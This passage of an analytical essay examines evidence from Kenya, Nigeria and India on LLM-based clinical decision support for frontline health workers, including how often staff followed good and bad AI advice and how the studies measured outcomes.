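In version 1, the officer pressed a button and chose one of four kinds of feedback, from a single paragraph to a long review of the case. The software sent the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the reply. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Some officers used the software only for complex or ambiguous cases, so it could not catch mistakes in cases that only looked simple. Staff also complained that it sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and that it had classified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

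*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025 and which runs without the officer pressing a button. Whenever the officer fills in one of the main fields (the patient's complaint, the notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan as it is.

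Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about incomplete histories. Because staff who see too many alerts begin to ignore them, Penda relaxed the rule on histories but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

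Three studies of AI Consult cover different periods and ask different questions.

| | Safety review | Roll-out study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of visits | July to September 2024 | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| AI Consult | Version 1, on request | Version 2, automatic | Version 2, automatic |
| Size | 1,469 visits | 39,849 visits, 106 officers | 9,691 patients, 103 officers |
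| Comparison group | None | Officers without alerts | Officers without alerts |
| Main question | Was the advice safe, and did officers follow it? | Did officers make fewer errors? | Did treatment fail less often? |
| Published | March 2026 | July 2025 | June 2026 |

### Harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits

For the safety review, Agweyu and colleagues recruited 30 Kenyan doctors to read records of visits in which an officer had asked version 1 for its longest form of feedback. Officers chose that form in only 15% of uses, according to Obong’o and colleagues, and some saved it for complex cases, so the reviewed visits may not be typical.

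The doctors found a safety concern in the officer's first notes in 547 visits (37%), most often an inappropriate medicine. They considered the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). Officers fully adopted that advice in 25 of these visits and partly adopted it in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 (58%). They did not act on it in the other 48. Penda's follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result.

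Agweyu and colleagues set this 58% beside a figure of 22% for beneficial advice, and conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. That would be alarming, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The 22% comes from 118 visits in which the AI's advice removed or reduced a risk in the first notes, divided by all the visits with such a risk. Officers did not receive good advice in every one of those. In 420 visits the risk remained, and the AI had given helpful guidance in 362 of them. So officers acted on helpful advice in 118 of 480 cases, or about 25%. (The abstract by Agweyu and colleagues describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but the full text gives 67 as fully and 51 as partly mitigated.)

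That correction is small. A bigger problem is that officers made no AI-induced change to their notes in 917 visits (62%), and how inaction counts depends on whether the AI was right. An officer who changes nothing has rejected good advice if the AI rightly objected to a dangerous plan, but appears to have adopted harmful advice if the AI wrongly approved one. Someone who never read the feedback would score 0% for adopting good advice and 100% for adopting harmful advice.

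In the serious cases, the AI often approved mistakes already in the notes. When the researchers reviewed the 37 visits with major safety concerns, they found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment. Among all the harmful responses, 37 left out a critical possible diagnosis. An officer can "adopt" either kind of error by leaving the notes unchanged. The gap between 58% and 25% may therefore reflect how seldom officers changed their notes more than a tendency to follow bad advice. A fairer comparison would count only the harmful recommendations that required a change.

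Under-reliance was the larger problem in absolute numbers. Officers ignored helpful guidance about a risk in 362 visits, while harmful advice ended up in their notes in 67 visits. They also reduced a risk in 118 visits, so the AI probably removed more risks than it introduced, but the counts don't measure how serious each risk was.

Officers had good reason to ignore some of the advice. For example, GPT-4o flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, though it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. An officer who works there every day can recognise that mistake without a medical degree. But in another visit, the model flagged signs of anaemia in a woman's blood results. The officer had diagnosed only a cold, and then added iron deficiency to the notes.

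The review can't show what officers would have done without the AI, because it had no comparison group and officers chose when to ask for feedback. Most records were judged by only one doctor each, and one doctor raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The doctors had to infer from the wording of the notes whether the AI had prompted a change.

### Getting officers to act on red alerts

For the roll-out study, Penda switched on version 2 for half of its officers, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. This let the researchers compare how often the two groups finished a visit with a problem that the AI rated as serious. Penda calls this the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red.

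At the start, the alerts made almost no difference. Both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Penda's clinical leaders reviewed the alerts officers were ignoring, judged most of them sound, and in March 2025 began a campaign to get officers to use them.

High-performing officers at each clinic became *peer champions*, who explained how they used the tool and coached colleagues. At regular training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which an officer had improved a patient's care by acting on a red alert. Each officer received their left-in-red rate and a ranking against their peers, which surprised many who were ignoring alerts. Penda praised the officers and clinics that did well. It also coached officers to write their notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, too late for an alert to help.

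By the end, officers with the alerts left about 20% of visits in red, while officers without them still left about 40%. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the AI, rated 5,666 visits for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction during campaign | Visits with an error during campaign, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 28% and 19% |
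| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 57% and 49% |

The last column is calculated from the relative reductions and Korom and colleagues' estimates of how many visits it takes to avoid one error (about 14 for treatment). In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could have been due to chance. During the campaign, all four reductions were statistically significant. Even then, by the doctors' standards, officers with the AI made a treatment error in about half of their visits.

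Those standards were not very consistent. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement of this kind usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one, so it casts more doubt on the 49% than on the improvement. OpenAI, which makes the model, also funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. (The two groups add up to 39,579 visits, so the headline figure of 39,849 may be a slip.)

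Korom and colleagues credit the campaign for much of the gain. It probably helped, but Penda changed other things in the same weeks. Alerts had been arriving late because the system slowed down when many officers used it at once, and red alerts did not always appear. Penda's engineers rewrote the software so that replies took under three seconds on average. Officers also had more time to get used to the tool. A fair test of coaching would give everyone working alerts but coach only half of them, which no one has done here.

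One of the two deaths in the study's safety reports shows why the technical faults matter. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen during the first month, and the software raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Penda could not establish whether the officer ever saw them. In the group without alerts, a young adult with chest pain died after the software logged red alerts that nobody could see. None of the 12 safety reports described advice that created a new risk.

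### What the left-in-red rate rewards

A low left-in-red rate means that an officer ends most visits with the AI's agreement. The rate is useful if the main problem is that officers ignore good advice, as seems to have been the case at Penda. But it also counts every justified refusal to follow the AI's advice as a failure. The doctors' ratings show how often a refusal could be justified.

| Last colour for that part of the record | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
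|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Visits that ended in red were more likely to contain errors in diagnosis and treatment. But the doctors found no treatment error in nearly a third of the visits that ended in red, and found at least one in a third of the visits that ended in green. For tests, the colour had no clear relationship with the doctors' judgement. An officer who changed the plan until every alert disappeared would sometimes spoil a good plan and would still miss many errors. If managers rank staff by how often they pass an AI system's checks, they also need to check whether staff still refuse bad advice.

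Coaching also did not help some of the officers who needed it most. Those who ignored the most alerts got worse towards the end of the campaign, while most of their colleagues improved. Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had disengaged from the tool in general.

Officers may have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the *first* check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the AI, but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Because the first check comes before any feedback on that part, Korom and colleagues conclude that officers had begun to avoid common mistakes without being prompted.

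Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Missing details can trigger a red alert, so officers may partly have learned to write down what the software checks for. By the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Doctors' ratings of the visits showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while ratings by two OpenAI models showed a reduction of 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM may give higher ratings to notes that an LLM checked as they were written. The doctors did find fewer errors of diagnosis and treatment, so the change was not only cosmetic. But nobody removed the alerts to see whether officers kept the improvement, which is how the colonoscopy researchers looked for deskilling.

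The median visit also took longer with the AI, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Three more minutes per patient is a serious drawback where officers see five or six patients an hour, as Njeri's team may do.

### A trial with patients' recovery as the outcome

Four days after the roll-out study ended, a randomised trial began at Penda's clinics. Researchers assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to get officers to use the alerts. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical help with the tool.

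Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which officers had the AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports failure in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for officer and clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

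The raw percentages show slightly more treatment failures with the AI, while the adjusted odds ratio shows fewer. This can happen when one group has more patients at clinics, or with officers, where treatment fails more often. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% in the other. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reports matches the adjusted odds ratio, not the raw percentages. Either difference could be due to chance.

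The family physicians also rated 2,000 sets of notes. Officers with the AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. Oddly, the trial found no such improvement in several specific decisions it measured separately.

| Decision | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision about antibiotics in patients with a fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
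| Started treatment after a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |
| Gave malaria drugs after a negative test or no test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but these groups are small and a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Still, the physicians may have given better marks partly because the notes explained the officer's reasoning more fully. Spending on antibiotics did fall, by about 15 US cents per patient after adjustment, more than the four cents per patient that the LLM cost to run. The visits were hardly longer this time, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

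### Good advice that officers did not follow

The trial's most direct evidence about oversight comes from the family physicians' review of 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases.

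At least 439 of the other 716 unjustified responses were cases of under-reliance, in which the physicians judged that an officer had no good reason for leaving out some or all of advice that was mostly or entirely sound. Even if officers responded wrongly to every piece of neutral or unsafe advice, that would explain only 82 of the 716, so at least 634 followed sound or mostly sound advice. Officers fully followed the advice in at most 195 of those 634, which leaves at least 439. Over-reliance, in the sense of accepting unsafe advice, happened in at most 42 cases.

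Officers did, however, follow 77% of the advice at least in part, though only 20% in full. A red alert may include advice to repeat a temperature reading, prescribe a different drug and arrange a follow-up visit, and an officer who followed only part of it may have done the most important of these. The totals do not show how important the omitted parts were.

The physicians were also judging from the record, whereas an officer may have known that the pharmacy was out of a drug or that the patient could not afford another test. Some of the 716 responses were probably more reasonable than they looked, although this is unlikely to explain most of them.

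Red alerts are also a poor place to look for over-reliance, because they appear only when the AI disagrees with the officer. If the AI misses a wrong diagnosis, its green tick may lead the officer to stop thinking about the diagnosis, and there will be no alert to review. The doctors in the roll-out study found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits that ended in green for diagnosis. That figure doesn't show whether the tick made officers less careful, since they might have made the same errors without it. Researchers could test this by comparing errors in visits where the software showed a green tick with errors in similar visits where it logged the tick without showing it.

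### Why better plans need not mean healthier patients

Alastair Denniston, who worked on the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. A patient who gets the wrong medicine for a cold usually recovers anyway. The researchers planned for AI Consult to halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and recruited enough patients to detect a drop of that size.

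The roll-out study suggests that they should have expected much less. Suppose that treatment errors cause every treatment failure, and that the AI prevents 12.7% of those errors. Failures would then fall by the same proportion, from 2.0% to about 1.75%, which is 2.5 fewer per 1,000 patients. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

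n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. With 0.02 and 0.0175, n is about 46,000. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the trial's planners multiplied their sample by 1.5 to allow for this. Doing the same here gives a total of about 138,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told NPR that about 139,000 would be needed, though he may have started from different assumptions. If only half of treatment failures came from errors, the effect would be half as large and the trial would need more than 550,000 patients.

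Treatment failure can also be a misleading measure of good care. In the roll-out study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought more care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. An officer who rightly refuses an antibiotic may therefore see more patients return with the same cough, and the trial could count those visits as failures. Other benefits, such as controlling blood pressure, take much longer than 14 days to appear.

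None of this proves that patients benefited. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large increase in failures is unlikely, but the trial cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none. Too few patients were admitted to hospital or died to compare the groups usefully (14 with the AI and 17 without).

### A network that already checked its staff

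Several features of the trial could have made the two groups more alike. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases with each other. Staff had access to version 1 during 2024, and many officers in the control group had presumably used version 2 in the months just before the trial. If they had learned from the alerts, as Korom and colleagues think, they would have kept some of the benefit during the trial.

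Penda also audits its officers' work regularly, organises peer review and gives them feedback on their performance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* gives this as a likely reason for the small effect, and suggests the AI might help more in clinics with fewer resources. The trial tested AI advice on top of supervision, so it can't show whether the AI could replace any of that supervision.

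The effect in poorer clinics could just as well be smaller. Penda has laboratories, imaging, a reasonable stock of medicines and reliable digital records, and Agweyu and colleagues argue that officers could act on the AI's advice only because they had these resources. A red alert recommending oxygen does not help a child if the clinic has no oxygen. Newer models than GPT-4o may give better advice, but that will not help much if officers leave out most of what they are told. Penda could work on that problem because its managers could see the AI's advice and each officer's final notes for more than 8,000 checks a day. Managers of a public clinic with paper records would not know which alerts their staff had ignored.

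## Nigeria: health workers deciding which AI suggestions to follow

The physicians who judged the Kenyan officers' responses to red alerts worked only from the written record, but in the Kano trial a physician examined every patient after the health worker did. This let Abaluck and colleagues compare each of the LLM's suggestions with the physician's decision for the same patient at the same visit, and measure whether the health workers followed the right ones.

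### Two plans and a second examination

Between 30 January and 26 May 2025, 21 health workers saw 660 patients, about 30 each. For each patient, the health worker wrote a plan and then revised it after feedback from the LLM. Either version could make a prescription depend on a test result. The physician took a fresh history before deciding on treatment, and that evening or the next day rated the two plans without being told which was revised.

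A software error put the unrevised plan first every time for the first few weeks, so the researchers threw out those ratings and used only the 491 patients seen from 25 February, about 450 of whom have usable ratings. The blinding was still imperfect. Physicians who guessed which plan had the LLM's help were right 58% of the time, and they tended to favour the plan they believed was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

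Because a physician can also be wrong, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, such as a fever in the past day or a month of tiredness. They limited the urine test to women and girls aged seven or over and the anaemia test to adults. Physicians wrote their own plans before seeing the test results.

Many of the patients needed care beyond a health worker's usual duties. In 77% of visits, the health worker said that outside the study she would have referred the patient to a physician.

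### Following 37% of good suggestions and 34% of bad ones

The LLM suggested 3.76 changes per patient. The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to label each suggestion "good" if following it would bring the plan closer to the physician's, or "bad" if it would take the plan further away. GPT-5 also compared the two plans to determine whether the health worker had followed each suggestion. The follow rates are the shares of suggestions that health workers followed.

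| Type of suggestion | Good, per patient | Bad, per patient | Good ones followed | Bad ones followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 0.49 | 0.43 | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.37 | 0.49 | 48% | 45% |
| Advice | 0.36 | 0.16 | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 0.73 | 0.22 | 24% | 23% |
| All | 1.98 | 1.32 | 37% | 34% |

For all suggestions together, the rates are 37.3% (0.739/1.980) and 33.5% (0.444/1.324). The remaining 0.45 suggestions per patient had no clear direction. Equal rates would mean the health workers could not tell good advice from bad, and they came close to that. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to eight percentage points if every suggestion is treated as an independent draw, which is only roughly right.

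If the health workers had instead picked 34% of all suggestions at random, they would have followed 0.67 good ones and 0.45 bad ones per patient. They actually followed 0.74 good ones and 0.44 bad ones. Compared with random picking, their judgement led them to follow about one more good suggestion for every 14 patients, and it barely reduced the number of bad ones they followed.

If the health workers had accepted every AI suggestion, their plans would have moved further towards the physicians'. Good suggestions outnumbered bad ones by 0.66 per patient overall, but by only 0.30 among those the health workers followed. That is not enough reason to tell health workers to accept everything, because a dangerous drug combination counts the same as an unnecessary urine test in these figures.

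The overall gap also understates health workers' skill. They were clearly better at judging suggestions about medicines, perhaps because they prescribe many of the same drugs every day. But over a third of the good suggestions were about the patient's history or examination, a type health workers seldom followed, and over a third of the bad ones were about tests, a type they often followed. If the bad suggestions had had the same mix of the four types as the good ones, health workers would have followed about 28% of them, and the gap would have been nine points instead of four.

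The low rate for history and examination is disappointing because a health worker's main advantage over the AI is that she can ask the patient another question. Some workers may have asked, learned nothing new and left the note unchanged, which would count as ignoring the suggestion.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) criticises official guidance on clinical AI because it calls for human oversight without explaining how to tell whether that oversight is working. Comparing these two follow rates is one way to tell. A clinic in Kano that recorded only how often its staff accepted advice would see a rate of 34%, and could not know whether they were being selective or choosing almost at random.

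### Many changes and little improvement

The feedback led health workers to change the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little benefit.

| Problem the physician found | Plans before the LLM's feedback | Change after it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing diagnosis | 43% | none |
| Wrong or unnecessary diagnosis | 19% | +0.2 points |
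| Missing medicine | 38% | −2.5 points |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 21% | +0.4 points |
| Missing care instructions | 41% | −2.2 points |
| Any error in treatment | 64% | −0.9 points |
| Short-term harm | 52% | −1.8 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 9% | −0.9 points |

Of the reductions, only those in missing medicines and missing instructions were statistically significant. Tests that the physician considered unlikely to be useful rose significantly, from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. Physicians judged the two plans equally harmful in 51% of cases. In the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original.

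The few patients with the worst plans may have benefited more. Abaluck and colleagues write that the share of plans with a severe expected loss of healthy life fell by 1.1 percentage points, which was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). However, their table shows a fall of 0.9 points, which was not significant even by that standard. Such plans made up only 3% to 5% of the total, so a real fall of one point would be the most valuable effect in the trial, though among 450 patients it amounts to four or five people.

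The laboratory results don't depend on the physicians' opinions.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, tested under the first plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested under the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition, tested under the first plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
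| Tested under the revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

Patients "without the condition" include untested patients who had no relevant symptoms. The LLM's feedback prevented some needless malaria tests (it was the dry season, when malaria is rare) but led to needless tests for the other two conditions. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more accurate.

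The plans would have missed 60 of the 79 positive results before the feedback and 59 after it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader adds safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. In Kano the LLM mostly failed on the same cases as the health workers, for the same reasons, and the set-up made this likely. The LLM read the health worker's notes, so a symptom she had not written down could not prompt it to suggest a test, and it was instructed to recommend only critical tests.

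In the one malaria case lost after the feedback, the LLM had correctly advised making sure that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. Counting advice only as accepted or rejected misses cases where an overseer tries to follow good advice and gets it wrong.

### Three reported errors in 642 consultations

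The health workers reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care after 95% of consultations, and reported that it had made an error after 0.5%, or about three out of 642. Yet they rejected almost 0.9 bad suggestions per patient, or more than 560 over the same number of consultations. They may not have counted many of these as errors, since a health worker can reject a test as not worth the money without thinking the suggestion medically wrong.

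Reporting an error also took more work than reporting a benefit. Under the trial's analysis plan, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025), health workers who agreed that the feedback "contained a medical error" had to describe the error, while those who agreed that the feedback had improved care did not have to explain anything. Abaluck and colleagues think the extra writing may explain the low number of error reports.

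The survey at the end of each health worker's stint supports this. Ten of 18 agreed that the LLM's feedback contained errors, although 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice. At the reported rate of 0.5% of consultations, a health worker would have only a 14% chance of reporting at least one error in 30 consultations. For ten of 18 (56%) to have noticed at least one, health workers would have to notice errors in about 2.7% of consultations, five times the reported rate. This assumes that all of them were equally likely to notice errors and remembered them later. Even 2.7% may be far below the true error rate. The analysis plan included a review of the LLM's mistakes by academic doctors, but the 2026 paper does not report the results.

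Hospitals have the same difficulty with reports of human error. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, staff at South African public hospitals say incidents go unreported because the form is long and complicated. *Speak Up For Safety* describes a hospital that introduced a short form with seven required fields instead of 16. Over two years, reports on the short form rose from 0.96 to 7.38 per 1,000 patient-days. Total reports rose much less, from a median of 188 a month to 220, so many short forms probably replaced long ones. The hospital also trained its staff to report, which may account for part of the increase.

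Asking for a written reason does not guarantee a useful one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of them, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". But asking for a reason can still change what people do. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a US trial found that doctors prescribed fewer inappropriate antibiotics when the software prompted them to justify each prescription, though a smaller pilot had found no clear effect.

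Requiring health workers to justify an action discourages it, and in Kano they had to justify reporting an AI error. A clinic could let them flag a suspicious suggestion with one tap and have a supervisor ask about it later. Errors that nobody notices would still go unreported. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* similarly notes that doctors report more errors when reporting is easy but are not always aware of their own mistakes. A count of three reported errors in 642 consultations therefore does not show that the AI is accurate.

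### What academic doctors saw in the notes

Academic doctors with four years of postgraduate training also rated both plans for 59 patients, with two doctors rating each case. They had the physician's notes and test results but had not met the patients.

| Effect of the LLM's feedback on the same 59 patients | Academic doctors | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in treatment | −16 points | −4 points |
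| Short-term harm | −13 points | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8 points | −7 points |
| Judged the less harmful of the two plans | +25 points | −7 points |

All four effects were statistically significant in the academic doctors' ratings, and none was in the on-site physicians' ratings. The two groups' estimates for long-term harm are nearly the same, and the academic doctors' estimate is more precise partly because they gave twice as many ratings. The groups disagreed mainly about which plan was better overall. They agreed about the short-term harm of individual plans hardly more often than chance (0.03 to 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

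Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to explain the difference. The reading is in the record and textbooks explain what to do about it, so an LLM and an academic reviewer who both see 163/107 will tend to object to the same omission. The physician in the clinic may have had reasons, not in the notes, to think it mattered less. Abaluck and colleagues add that retrospective review favors internally consistent records and cannot account for what the clinician missed or chose not to write down.

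Judging overseers by the written record can make following the AI look better than it was. If a health worker rejects advice for a good reason that she doesn't write down, a reviewer will count the rejection as under-reliance. If she accepts advice that fits the note but not the patient, the reviewer will approve.

But distance from the patient may not be the whole explanation. The researchers also had GPT-5 assess the harm from the plans in the main sample, and it found reductions of only one or two points, neither of them significant. GPT-5 graded harshly, predicting short-term harm from 96% of the original plans, which left little room to detect an improvement. The 59 patients were also not typical, because the researchers chose cases where the on-site physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. Academic doctors might have seen less improvement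 in ordinary cases.

The on-site physicians were not necessarily right about blood pressure either. Specialists are well placed to judge long-term risk from records, but only someone who sees the patient can check whether the records are accurate and complete. A programme could have specialists read a large sample of records and pay for second examinations of a small random sample of patients.

### Giving the LLM the physician's observations

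Poor notes could produce poor advice, much as members of the public get worse answers from chatbots when they describe their symptoms badly. In the earlier test, Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's account of the symptoms and examination but kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan.

Suggestions about tests improved. Good ones rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient and bad ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42, making good ones slightly more common. Suggestions about medicines and advice hardly changed. Across all types, bad suggestions fell by about 6%, from 1.32 to 1.25 per patient. Given the margin of error, better observations might have removed anywhere from none to 15% of them.

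So the health workers' notes explain only a small part of the bad advice, unless the physicians' notes were missing the same facts. The test could also exaggerate the benefit of better notes, because the physician who supplied the observations had written the plan used as the reference standard, and doctors tend to record findings that support their decisions.

LLMs have done better when someone else framed the problem. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* reports that LLMs answered community health workers' written questions better than local experts did. It also cautions that answering a single question does not reflect the complexity of daily practice, and that health workers might not follow the advice.

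### How wrong the labels could be

The follow rates depend on treating the physician's plan as correct, and the laboratory results give some reason to doubt that. The physicians' plans would have missed 63 of the 79 positive tests (most of them for anaemia), slightly more than the health workers' plans. But the academic doctors found a serious error by the physician in only two of the 59 cases they reviewed.

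GPT-5 may also have mislabelled suggestions, and Abaluck and colleagues report no check of its labels against a human reader's. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier analysis in slides with the same title as the analysis plan. They counted 2.83 suggestions per patient, of which 1.38 narrowed the gap with the physician's plan and 0.73 widened it. Good suggestions outnumbered bad ones by almost two to one, compared with three to two in the published paper. The slides also report that the LLM addressed fewer than 10% of the differences between the health worker's plan and the physician's, or about 0.3 per patient, which is hard to reconcile with 1.38 suggestions per patient that narrowed the gap.

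Random mislabelling makes an overseer look less discerning than she is. If a share m of the suggestions under each label is wrong, for whatever reason, then

observed gap = (1 − 2m) × true gap

The observed gap of 3.8 points corresponds to a true gap of 6.3 points if a fifth of the labels are wrong, and about 13 points if 35% are wrong. So even with fairly inaccurate labels, the health workers would have followed a large share of the bad advice. The formula would understate their skill further if the mistakes in the labels were not random, for instance if patients told health workers things they did not tell the physician.

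The health workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans. With no patient at risk, they may have been less careful about rejecting bad suggestions. But they had no patient pressing them for medicine and no clinic income to consider, and they knew researchers were watching, all of which could have made their decisions better than usual. The trial cannot show which effect was stronger. Sautmann and colleagues point out that these health workers were better trained than most in Nigeria, so those in ordinary clinics might filter the AI's suggestions less well.

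In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. The Kenyan trial is compatible with that conclusion. According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, officers there made better decisions, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly. However, the Kano trial tested only one way of giving advice and used an old model, which its registry entry lists as a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini (Abaluck and colleagues, 2026). A current model would probably make fewer bad suggestions, so health workers would follow fewer of them even if they still accepted a third.

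## Rajasthan: passing a chatbot's unanswered questions to nurse-midwives

The LLMs in Nairobi and Kano commented on plans that health workers had already written. ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot in the Indian state of Rajasthan, instead answers health workers' questions, so a worker may have no answer of her own to compare with the reply. Its users also have much less training. They are Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), village women who advise households on pregnancy, vaccination and family planning after three to four weeks of initial training. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) describes the chatbot's design and first field trial.

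An ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi. The software searches a knowledge base curated by doctors that includes government guidelines and ASHA training manuals, and GPT-4 writes an answer from what the search returns. If the knowledge base has no answer, the software sends the ASHA "I don't know" and forwards her question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. An LLM combines their replies and returns the most common answer. If fewer than three relevant replies arrive, or the vote is tied, the question goes to more nurse-midwives. Doctors on the research team approve any additions to the knowledge base.

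The software came from an eye hospital in Bangalore. Patients there received the LLM's reply at once, marked as unverified, and a doctor or coordinator was supposed to confirm or correct every answer later. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports that users said they trusted the system because of this check.

ASHABot's designers dropped the rule because nurse-midwives were already overstretched, and the field trial supports their reasoning. ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions. Getting three opinions on each would have taken at least 4,836 replies, compared with 792 for just the 264 questions that the chatbot could not answer. The old rule would also be expensive at national scale. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* estimates that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working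 day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its reviewers.

### Testing the answers before launch

In a pilot, field workers from Khushi Baby, the non-profit that runs ASHABot, asked it 374 questions and judged the replies. They rated 273 as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete and 9 as inaccurate. The other 75 replies were "I don't know". The field workers, who were not doctors, therefore judged 3% of the 299 substantive answers to be inaccurate.

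Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in the government documents, such as inconsistent dosages. Most of the "I don't know" replies came from translation and transcription errors. In one case, the software translated the Hindi word "ASHA" as "hope". The chatbot therefore sometimes could not answer questions that any nurse-midwife would find easy, and gave definite answers where its sources were wrong.

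The researchers also had doctors, nurse-midwives and community health officers (who have a nursing degree) answer 50 of the questions independently, and an LLM compared ASHABot's answers with theirs. Two doctors then rated other samples directly. Ramjee and colleagues report average accuracy of 85% or more in every comparison. The published means and standard deviations match exactly if a wrong answer scores one-third and a right one scores 1, and if the LLM's averages leave out answers it could not classify, so the averages are not simply the share of correct answers. The last two columns are calculated using these two assumptions.

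| Standard for judging ASHABot | Published accuracy | Answers counted | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
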